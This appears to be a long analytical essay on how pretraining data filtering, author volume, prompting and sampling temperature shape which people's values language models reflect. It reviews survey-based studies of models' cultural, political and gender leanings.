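Developers justify these choices with benchmark scores. DCLM's team chose this type of classifier because the resulting models did better on general tests, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). But the best corpus depends on the test. *SmolLM2* compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on exam-style questions, while the DCLM model, trained on more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. The team found that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well. *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss family of open models, reports using FineWeb-Edu, DCLM pages that pass the same educational filter, and a third set that a different classifier had picked for "structured and knowledge-rich content".

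Filtering for educational text can greatly reduce the weight given to people who write informally. Deas and colleagues compared 12 corpora and found that FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of documents labelled as African American English, at 0.0009%. The share was about 30 times as high in FineWeb, the larger corpus it came from. Their dialect classifier makes many mistakes in both corpora, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure. They also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English.

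Developers have also applied the educational standard to other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes translating FineWeb's rating instructions into Portuguese and having GPT-4o apply them. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the same five-point scale. Which Brazilian authors count therefore depends partly on an American company's model and on instructions first written for English. Standards made within a language can also go wrong. The filter in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores text by its resemblance to the Somali Wikipedia, and it gives lower scores to news that contains many Somali names.

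Some developers now have models rewrite web pages before training on them. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, released at the end of 2024, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Much of the synthetic text is web pages that a model reworded, summarised or turned into questions and answers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rewriting for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Training once on each of ten rewritten versions of a text gave 28.9% accuracy on a test of factual recall, compared with 23.8% for ten passes over the original. Rewriting complicates effective weight because each version acts as another pass over the author's facts, and perhaps opinions, but in a model's wording. The author's dialect or angry tone could disappear even though a version of the page remains in the corpus.

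### The case for filtering

An unfiltered crawl makes poor training data, and there is strong evidence that filtering improves capability. OpenAI found that its classifier made GPT-3 better at predicting several kinds of text outside the training data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares two classifiers for Arabic. The educational classifier kept fewer words (137 billion, against 171 billion), yet the model trained on them had the highest average accuracy over ten tests. But stricter filters don't always help. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that, for German, a FineWeb-Edu-style filter did no better than no filter, while a DCLM-style filter did help.

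Filtering also removes abuse and deliberate falsehood. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that the developers of a Dutch model chose mostly curated and moderated sources because sites like Reddit can be full of discriminatory or offensive opinions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites Russian state propaganda as a reason to filter content. Few people would want every author to count equally if that included spammers and propagandists. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would also rather be left out.

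These are good reasons to filter, but they don't show that developers need the particular preferences that the audits found. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers help by discarding the worst pages, not because the remaining pages resemble the examples of good text. One classifier had learned to judge pages partly by length because its good examples happened to be short. If classifiers generally help by removing the worst pages, developers could probably choose more varied examples, or audit the pages they reject, without making their models much less capable. Filtering may also affect models' values less than it affects which authors are included, since there is some evidence that curation barely changes a corpus's political direction.

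### What developers disclose

Fully open projects publish their data, filters and mixture weights, so outsiders can calculate effective weights. The largest companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI released the full table of sources for GPT-3, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it did not disclose how it had built the dataset. Researchers could also audit base models for unintended effects of filtering, but Murray-Rust and colleagues note that companies seldom report at this level.

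The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the main public datasets they used, describe their crawling, and say whether they trained on users' data or synthetic text. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. They need only report the total amount of text as one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

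People will learn something from these summaries about where the text came from, but little about what share of it developers kept and nothing about how many passes they made over it in training. California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why. But a high-level description is enough, so a developer can comply with both laws without publishing figures like those in the GPT-3 table.

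## Is next-token prediction a vote weighted by volume of text?

A base model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. In an idealised model, each probability is an average over the authors in the corpus, weighted by how much of each author's writing the model trained on (the author's effective weight). "A vote weighted by volume" is therefore a fair first description of pretraining. But the prompt changes the weights, and the method for picking words from the probabilities can change the result completely.

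### Why the best prediction is an average

Suppose a yes-or-no question appears many times in a corpus, and the next word is "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time. The training penalty is a negative logarithm, so if the model gives "yes" a probability *m*, its average penalty is:

−0.3 ln *m* − 0.7 ln(1 − *m*)

A model that puts nearly all its probability on "no", with *m* at 0.01, has an average penalty of 1.39, because the penalty is very large whenever "yes" comes next. A model that gives both answers 0.5 averages 0.69. The lowest possible average is 0.61, which the model reaches when *m* is exactly 0.3. The model therefore does best by matching the frequencies of both answers in the text, including the minority answer.

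The same is true for any number of possible next tokens. The average penalty, or cross-entropy, equals the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's frequencies and is zero only when they match. Given enough data, a large enough network and training that finds the best solution, the model's probabilities should therefore converge on those of the corpus. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) relies on this result under the same conditions.

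The corpus's frequencies depend in turn on its authors. For each author *a*, let *w*(*a*) be the author's share of effective weight, P(*c* | *a*) the frequency of a context *c* in the author's writing, and P(*y* | *a*, *c*) the probability that the author continues *c* with *y*. The share of the training text in which *a* writes *c* and then *y* is the product of all three. Adding this up over the authors, and dividing by the share in which anyone writes *c*, gives the model's ideal prediction:

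P(*y* | *c*) = sum over authors of [weight of *a* in *c*] × P(*y* | *a*, *c*)

weight of *a* in *c* = *w*(*a*) P(*c* | *a*) ÷ sum over all authors *b* of *w*(*b*) P(*c* | *b*)

An author's weight in a context *c* is thus proportional to their effective weight multiplied by how often they write *c*. It equals the chance that they wrote a randomly chosen occurrence of *c* in the training text. This holds even if the model has no information about who wrote what.

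*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weighted average for a model trained on several experts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* uses a similar sum, with hidden concepts in place of authors. Dividing a corpus by author is sometimes not the most useful choice, since the same person may write quite differently in a job application and an anonymous forum post.

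### Two groups and one question

Suppose two groups of people wrote a hypothetical corpus. Group A has 1,000 authors, who write one unit of text each and answer yes to a certain question in 80% of what they write about it. Group B has 50 authors, who write 100 units each and answer yes in 20% of what they write about it. The question takes up the same share of both groups' text.

If each person had an equal vote, the result would be 77% yes:

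(1,000 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) ÷ 1,050 = 0.77

But group B wrote 5,000 of the 6,000 units, so the ideal model's probability of yes is only 30%:

(1,000 × 0.8 + 5,000 × 0.2) ÷ 6,000 = 0.30

Fewer than 5% of the authors have turned a large majority into a minority. They did not have to persuade anyone or even know about the model, because the penalty is calculated over tokens, regardless of how many people wrote them. Filtering and repetition would change the 30% by changing each group's effective weight, but they would not give each author an equal vote unless a developer designed them to.

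Now suppose someone asks the question in a way that is ten times as common, per unit of text, in group A's writing as in group B's. Perhaps it uses A's slang. Group A's 1,000 units now count like 10,000 against B's 5,000, which gives A two-thirds of the weight, and the probability of yes rises to 60%:

(10,000 × 0.8 + 5,000 × 0.2) ÷ 15,000 = 0.60

The prompt has changed how much each group's writing counts, without any author changing their mind or anyone retraining the model. The two answers become equally likely when the prompt's wording is five times as common in A's writing as in the other group's. If the prompt affects only the balance between the groups, though, the probability of yes stays between 20% and 80%, the levels within the two groups.

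Real models respond to prompts in a broadly similar way. Andreas discusses a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of a model's answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of these prompts contained the answers, but they made different kinds of author more likely, which the formula would require for such a change. However, the professor prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so the model may partly have been following a description of the task.

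### Opinion pools

Statisticians have studied this kind of averaging since at least 1961, as a way for panels of experts to reach a joint forecast. In a linear opinion pool, the group's probability for an event is the weighted average of its members' probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of three climate scientists who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.5. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the many rival rules that statisticians had proposed by then.

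When all members give the same probabilities, a linear pool matches them, and its probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with both of these attractive properties. However, the weights have to be the same for every event. If a panel gives each expert more weight on the expert's own subject, the resulting probabilities may not add up properly.

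A language model follows this rule, even though each author's weight varies with the context. The corpus uses fixed weights, *w*(*a*), to pool the authors' probabilities for whole documents, and the model then conditions on the part of the document it has been given. This conditioning changes the authors' weights, but the model's probabilities still add up.

The order of these steps matters. A pooling rule is "externally Bayesian" if a group gets the same answer whether its members learn something before or after pooling their opinions. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes which rules have this property. Linear pools generally lack it. In the example above, showing the prompt to each group first would leave A at 80% and B at 20%, and pooling them with the original weights would give 30% again. A language model pools first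 and conditions afterwards, which gives 60%.

Linear pools also create correlations that no member believes in. Suppose each group answers a second question at the same rates as the first, and the two answers are unrelated within each group. They are still related in the pooled text, because a yes to the first question makes it more likely that the writer belongs to group A, which raises the probability of a second yes from 30% to 47%. This may be a defect in a panel of forecasters, but it is essential to a language model because it is how the earlier part of a document helps to predict the rest.

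Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as a way to get at the truth. If several experts each reach a probability of 0.9 from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a figure above 0.9, but the average is still 0.9. Fair representation might require equal weights, while getting at the truth would be a reason to give more weight to the more competent people. Weighting people by how much they wrote is not designed to do either.

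Next-token prediction may still favor expertise by accident on factual questions. Abreu and colleagues point out that a lawyer is more likely than other people to comment on questions of law. In their analysis of two experts, a model trained to imitate both can outperform each of them only if the expert more likely to write about a question also tends to answer it better. Where that is true, the context gives weight to expertise. This is much less reassuring on moral questions. The people who write most about abortion probably care about it more than others do, but there's no obvious reason to think their views are wiser or more typical.

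Researchers have mostly looked for hidden voting rules in post-training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for aggregation, but its examples are auctions, ranking models and preference training, not pretraining. Work it cites finds that the usual way of learning from human comparisons resembles a Borda count. If so, the people who wrote the corpus and the raters who compare outputs influence the same model under quite different rules.

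### Decoding as a voting rule

After a model produces its probabilities, software chooses a token, a step called decoding. The simplest method is to draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example, this has the same effect as picking an author at random, in proportion to their weight, and letting that author answer. Social choice theorists call the equal-weight version a random ballot. Over many runs, 30% of the answers are yes, so group A keeps its share, although each user sees only one answer.

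Developers and users often make the choice less random by lowering the "temperature". The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0, it always chooses the most likely token. The table applies this to the two prompts in the example.

| Temperature | Yes, neutral prompt | Yes, prompt typical of group A |
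|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 88% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, the model always outputs "no" for the neutral prompt, even though an equal vote of the authors would give 77% "yes". A small change in wording can also reverse the output. The model always outputs "no" if the wording is four times as common in group A's text as in group B's, and always "yes" if it is six times as common, although the underlying probability of "yes" rises only from 47% to 53%.

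Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theorists have developed many rules that output probabilities. They suggest that on a controversial question it may be fairer to vary the answer, because any single answer will leave out some of what one side considers relevant. But few people would want random answers about drug doses, so the case for keeping minority shares is strongest where people disagree about values.

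The case for low temperature comes from questions with right answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass the best players in its training data.

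This happens because weak players often find good moves but blunder in different ways. Averaging spreads the blunders thinly over many moves, and a low temperature then removes them. Zhang and colleagues proved that the low temperature is necessary in their idealised setting, where every expert has equal weight and faces the same positions. Without it, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best one. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from large gains in a few positions. They also found less variety in the moves of the players rated up to 1500, which may be why the third model had less to gain.

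They describe low-temperature sampling as majority voting, which is slightly misleading because the likeliest answer under an average need not be anyone's favourite. Suppose one author gives 55% to a left-wing policy and 45% to a compromise, while another gives 55% to a right-wing policy and 45% to the same compromise. The compromise wins with an average of 45%, against 27.5% for each of the others, but it would have received no votes if both authors had voted for their favourite. The theory also gives authors equal weights, whereas in a real collection of games, someone who plays every day counts for more than someone who plays once.

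Sampling at a low temperature can also produce an answer that most of the text opposes. Software chooses one token at a time, and people can express the same opinion in several ways. If 30% of authors begin with "Yes", 25% with "No", 25% with "Not" and 20% with "Never", the most likely first token is "Yes", although 70% of the authors disagree. Candidates with similar policies can lose an election the same way, by splitting the vote.

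Abreu and colleagues found a similar benefit with factual knowledge. They created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about as many as a single expert at a temperature of 1. The false beliefs were random, so the experts rarely shared the same one. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, and lowering the temperature would then make the model repeat the popular mistake more often.

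A low sampling temperature removes less common opinions on euthanasia by the same process that removes less common chess moves. Software can check whether a discarded move was a blunder, but there is no comparable way to show that a discarded opinion was an error.

### Why text is a poor ballot

Voters all answer the same question and mean the answers they give, but most writing isn't a deliberate answer to a shared question. An article against the death penalty may quote at length several people who support it, and a model learns to predict those sentences too. Next-token prediction combines the probabilities that people will write certain words, which can be very different from the probabilities they assign to a claim. If every weather forecaster thinks rain is 60% likely but simply writes "expect rain", a model trained on their reports will predict those words almost every time, whereas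 an opinion pool of their probabilities would give 60%.

People also tend to write about what they like best. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people usually suggest their favourite option and rarely rank them all. A compromise that nearly everyone would accept may therefore hardly appear in the text. The paper raises the possibility that models trained on such language could reproduce some of its polarisation without anyone intending it.

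The earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much information this loses. Option C won the Borda count among the 23 voters because many ranked it second. If each voter wrote a single sentence naming a favourite, 39% of the sentences would name B, 35% A and 26% C. An ideal model would learn these shares perfectly but could not infer from them that C was the Borda winner.

Not writing about a question also differs from abstaining in a vote. Someone who abstains usually knows that an election is happening, whereas someone who has never written about euthanasia may lack internet access, fear the consequences or think the answer too obvious to mention. The formula gives all of them zero weight on the question. Views that almost everyone shares could be rare in a corpus because they seem too obvious to write down, while disputed ones fill thousands of pages.

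People who never write about a topic may still have some influence on what a model says about it, because real models don't simply look up averages. Most long contexts occur only once. In Zhang and colleagues' chess data, nearly every position after about the fifteenth move was unique. If a context appears once in a corpus, the word that followed it has a frequency of 100%, and a model that copied this would only be memorising. A useful model has to draw on similar contexts instead. A cookery writer who never mentions euthanasia might therefore slightly affect the model's answers about it, for example by helping the model learn how people of a certain background tend to write and argue.

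Models can also combine what different authors know. If one person writes that a certain novelist wrote a book and another writes where that novelist was born, a model may be able to work out where the book's author was born, even if neither person could. Abreu and colleagues studied questions like this that none of their simulated experts could answer alone. A plain average of the authors' predictions cannot answer them, because it gives no probability to a reply that no author would give. By the same reasoning, a model might combine one group's principles with another group's facts and produce a moral conclusion that none of its authors holds.

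But a real network has limited capacity, so it can't fit every author perfectly. Improving its predictions for a group that supplies 20% of the text reduces the average penalty far more than the same improvement for a group that supplies 0.01%. Besides giving small groups less weight, the model may therefore predict a cruder version of what they would say.

### Many characters and no opinion

Another view is that a base model simulates many possible authors, so its output shouldn't be read as their pooled opinion. Andreas argues that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, and that only the authors it simulates in a particular context have beliefs. Similarly, if 30% of a library's books on some question say yes, that doesn't mean the library believes yes is 30% likely.

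Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so the average author's opinion does little to help predict the next words. To continue sensibly, the model has to predict what else someone who believes this would say.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a base model to a player in a game of 20 questions who never settles on an object. The model answers consistently with its earlier replies, then names an object that fits them. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, they argue, the model keeps open a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far. They conclude that a base model has no authentic voice and no beliefs or preferences of its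 own. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) retains the idea of a distribution over possible characters, and Marks and colleagues similarly treat prompting as conditioning a predictive model.

The formula's weight for an author in a given context is also the probability that this author is the one writing, so the formula describes both an average of opinions and a guess about who is speaking. The guess becomes more certain as a document grows. Suppose the two groups answer a series of questions at their usual rates, and a document so far contains eight yeses and two noes. A member of group A is 4,096 times as likely as a member of group B to produce those answers. Even after allowing for B's fivefold advantage in volume, the chance that the writer belongs to A is 99.9%. The model should now predict yes 80% of the time, which is group A's rate, instead of 30%, the volume-weighted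 average of the two groups.

Volume matters most when the context contains little information about the writer. With an almost empty prompt, the probability of each character is close to its author's share of effective weight. The simulation view is consistent with this. Andreas's network produced its three types of author about equally often because they had written about equal numbers of articles, and the formula implies that a type with ten times as many articles would have appeared about ten times as often. But the simulation view does give a good reason not to call the resulting 30% the model's opinion, since it is closer to the probability of meeting someone who says yes.

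The two descriptions also suggest different tests of a model. If it holds a single pooled opinion, variation in its answers to a repeated question can be treated as noise, but if it contains several points of view, the variation should have a structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this structure in seven open models by having them choose repeatedly between pairs of items. One task posed moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

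The 23 voters' majority choices formed a cycle that no single ranking can produce, even though each voter was perfectly consistent. A model that reproduced those choices would seem inconsistent too. Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies they observed in models' choices, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

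On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ran from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents. This fits the idea of many voices, which Chawla and colleagues call a "parliament of thoughts", but differences in values cannot explain all of the variety. It took about 4.9 rankings to describe the choices of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 about which American city has more people, even though that question has a correct answer. Some of the rankings may reflect competing rules of thumb or gaps in knowledge. Chawla and colleagues attribute the mixture to both the millions of authors and the raters in post-training, and their experiment does not separate the two.

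## Whose values do models express when surveyed?

If a corpus gives some authors more weight than others, the finished model might lean towards those authors' values. Researchers have mostly tested this with questionnaires written for people. They put the questions to a model and see which countries' residents give the most similar answers. Many use the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks large representative samples about religion, family, politics, work and trust, mostly in face-to-face interviews.

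### Measuring the distance to a country

Researchers can treat a model's answer to a multiple-choice question as a set of probabilities, one for each option. They read these probabilities directly from the model or estimate them by asking the question many times. A country's answer is the share of its respondents who chose each option.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compare a model's answer probabilities with a country's using the Jensen–Shannon distance. They average the two sets of probabilities, measure how far each set is from that average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and take the square root of the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (no overlap). Similarity is 1 minus the distance, averaged over all the questions.

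One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. If every other answer counts as a vote for democracy, the model's similarity is only about 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians.

Most people in a country may hold a view that conflicts with human rights, so a large distance is not always a fault. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) therefore compared five models' answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters as well as with the WVS.

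### The studies of 2023 and 2024

The best-known result comes from *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which compared World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries with 1,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT to each of the same questions. For each country, the paper measured similarity by correlating GPT's answers with residents' average answers on 262 variables. Across the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, that distance had a correlation of −0.70 with similarity to GPT, so people in countries culturally further from the United States tended to answer less like GPT. In a separate analysis of overall closeness, GPT was nearest to the United States and Uruguay and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

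Similarity to GPT also rose with a country's human development (a correlation of 0.85), income per person (0.85) and share of people online (0.69). These traits are too closely correlated with one another to show which one matters. The weaker correlation with internet access is only slight evidence against online authorship as the main cause, because the share of people online is a poor guide to how much text a country contributes to a corpus.

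Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test of thinking style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because they are used together. People in WEIRD countries pair by category more often, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. However, GPT was an outlier relative to every country on some of the main dimensions of variation in the WVS data, so even if Americans' answers are the closest to GPT's, they may not be very similar.

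Durmus and colleagues put 2,556 questions from the WVS and Pew Research Center's global surveys to a model built by Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked it how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards that country's, sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model gave that option a probability of 74% when asked how a Russian would respond.

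*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later updated with newer models) placed five OpenAI models on a map of cultural values alongside 107 countries and territories. Political scientists place countries on this map using answers to just ten questions. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied considerably on the traditional-secular axis.

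The paper lists the nearest countries for four models, and the United States is not among the closest three for any of them. The closest include Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and New Zealand. This is surprising if volume of text explains the result, because Finns must have written a tiny share of these models' training data. The Americans who write most online may be more secular than the average American, which would fit with Reddit's users being young and educated. Post-training could also have moved the models in that direction, but the study tested neither explanation.

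The prompt described each model as "an average human being" or something similar. Most people do not live in northern Europe, so a model that followed this prompt literally and had learned the survey results should have landed near the middle of the map. The result may therefore reflect a mistaken picture of the average person as well as the model's own values.

### Newer models and everyday requests

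People rarely give chatbots survey questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and mostly used the same two axes of values. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer a reply that draws on faith or a secular one. The researchers, mostly at Meta, showed such choices to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They also had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. On replies with known labels, GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time.

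In every country, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced position. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. Americans' preferences were also spread around the middle, so the models did not represent Americans well either. However, this compares what people like to read with what models write, and a religious person may still prefer a secular reply to a request for travel tips.

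The models could evidently express a wider range of human values than their default replies did. When Zhang and colleagues drew four separate replies to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not reliably help, although it should bring out more minority views in an ideal model that had learned its authors' views in proportion.

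In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using seven languages, and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. They first asked in English without mentioning a country. They then either changed only the language or asked, in the local language, how someone from the country would answer. The table shows how far each change moved the answers from the English ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer it brought them to people's answers. A negative number means the gap grew.

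| Model | Movement, language only | Gain in closeness | Movement, predicting a local person | Gain in closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Naming the country helped most for places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the English-speaking countries needed only small, selective adjustments. This is indirect evidence that the default answers of all four models, including the Chinese-developed Qwen, are closer to those countries.

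Even the best prediction left most of the gap. For GPT-5.4, the gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The models did best on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known. They did much worse on trust in institutions, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

### Asking in another language

The table also shows that changing the language of the questions changed the models' answers but did not reliably bring them closer to the answers of that language's speakers. Durmus and colleagues had seen this earlier, when their model was asked questions in Russian and still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians.

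Several other studies found similar results. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with WVS data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and found that greater skill in a language does not necessarily bring a model closer to the values of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one model for moral judgments in many languages. Its answers varied with the language, but they best matched those of people in WEIRD countries.

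As a partial exception, the Meta study found that the lean towards secular and self-expression values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The effect may depend on the model, the language and the kind of question.

If a model simply averaged over the authors likely to have written a prompt, it should give nearly all the weight to people who write in Russian when asked a question in Russian. Its answers should then differ sharply from its English ones, and probably be closer to those of Russians. They often aren't, perhaps partly because models apply what they learn from English text in other languages, or because post-training gives the assistant a single character that it keeps in every language. The people who write Russian web pages may also differ from the people who answer surveys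 in Russia. Countries with quite different values share languages such as Spanish and Arabic, so the language of a question is a poor guide to which country's answers a model should match.

### Is there a male skew?

"Male" here could mean that a model's opinions are closer to men's than to women's, or that it treats men and women differently. The studies above provide little evidence about the first because they compare models with whole countries. A closer match to men's opinions would also be hard to detect, since men and women in the same country usually answer values questions much more similarly than people in different countries do. The models' lean towards self-expression values, which include support for gender equality, is no obvious sign of such a match, because women tend to support gender equality more strongly than men.

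There is more evidence on the second meaning. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) reports two tests of ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In the first, the researchers asked the models to imagine who had written childish sentences about stereotyped interests, such as a doll or a Superman figure. Two models attributed "masculine" sentences to girls more often than "feminine" sentences to boys. Three did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference.

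In the second test, the researchers asked models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version 50 times, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 and 7.00, but accepted torture equally for both. Llama 4 Scout, which always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, which always answered 7, did not treat the sexes differently.

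Eight of the ten models showed a significant gender difference in at least one test. In the second test, seven rated harm to a man as more acceptable in at least one comparison, and none significantly favoured men. Bolzoni and Capraro note that people also tend to protect women from harm in such dilemmas, and that the models may be amplifying an intuition in their training data. But in an earlier study of three GPT models, Capraro and colleagues attributed similar results to post-training rather than the corpus.

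These results give no evidence that male authorship is the cause. Men or women might equally have written the text from which a model learned to protect women, and no one varied the sex of the authors. The differences between models also suggest that each developer's choices matter, since a male-dominated web would influence all of them. The companies keep their data and training methods secret, so outsiders can't check.

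### Forced choices and unstable scores

Questionnaires can also produce opinions that a model would not otherwise express. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test. Respondents must agree or disagree with each of the test's 62 statements about politics and society, with no neutral option. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force a choice.

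When Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing models to pick an option, none of the ten models consistently picked one, and several never did. In 95 of the 100 invalid responses they examined, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Forced answers may therefore be a poor guide to what users see.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart. But it remained economically left and libertarian under all ten wordings, as did the other model tested this way.

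Scores for culture can be just as unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking of the countries closest to a model therefore deserves little trust if it is based on only one format.

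Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they offered four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o showed preferences between countries. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison. The earlier ranking therefore describes how the model behaves when it has to choose. The result doesn't rule out a hidden preference, since training can also produce a polite refusal to choose.

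The Values Survey Module, a questionnaire built on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of culture, poses a further problem because it adds to each score a constant that researchers choose themselves. Asseri and Asseri (2026) explain in *Calibrated to Whom?* that nobody has published the constants used for the countries' scores, so the distance between a model and a country is undefined. They avoided this problem by comparing a model, JEV, only with itself. JEV returns a probability for each option and never writes text. When the prompt described no respondent, its answers were closer to those it gave for Americans than to those it gave for Saudis in 15 of 16 combinations of language and question format, though they were still quite far from both.

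Another objection to surveying models is that they hold no opinions of their own. Lin (2024) argues partly on those grounds, in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, that models can't replace human respondents. The objection matters less when the question is whether some people's values appear more often in the output.

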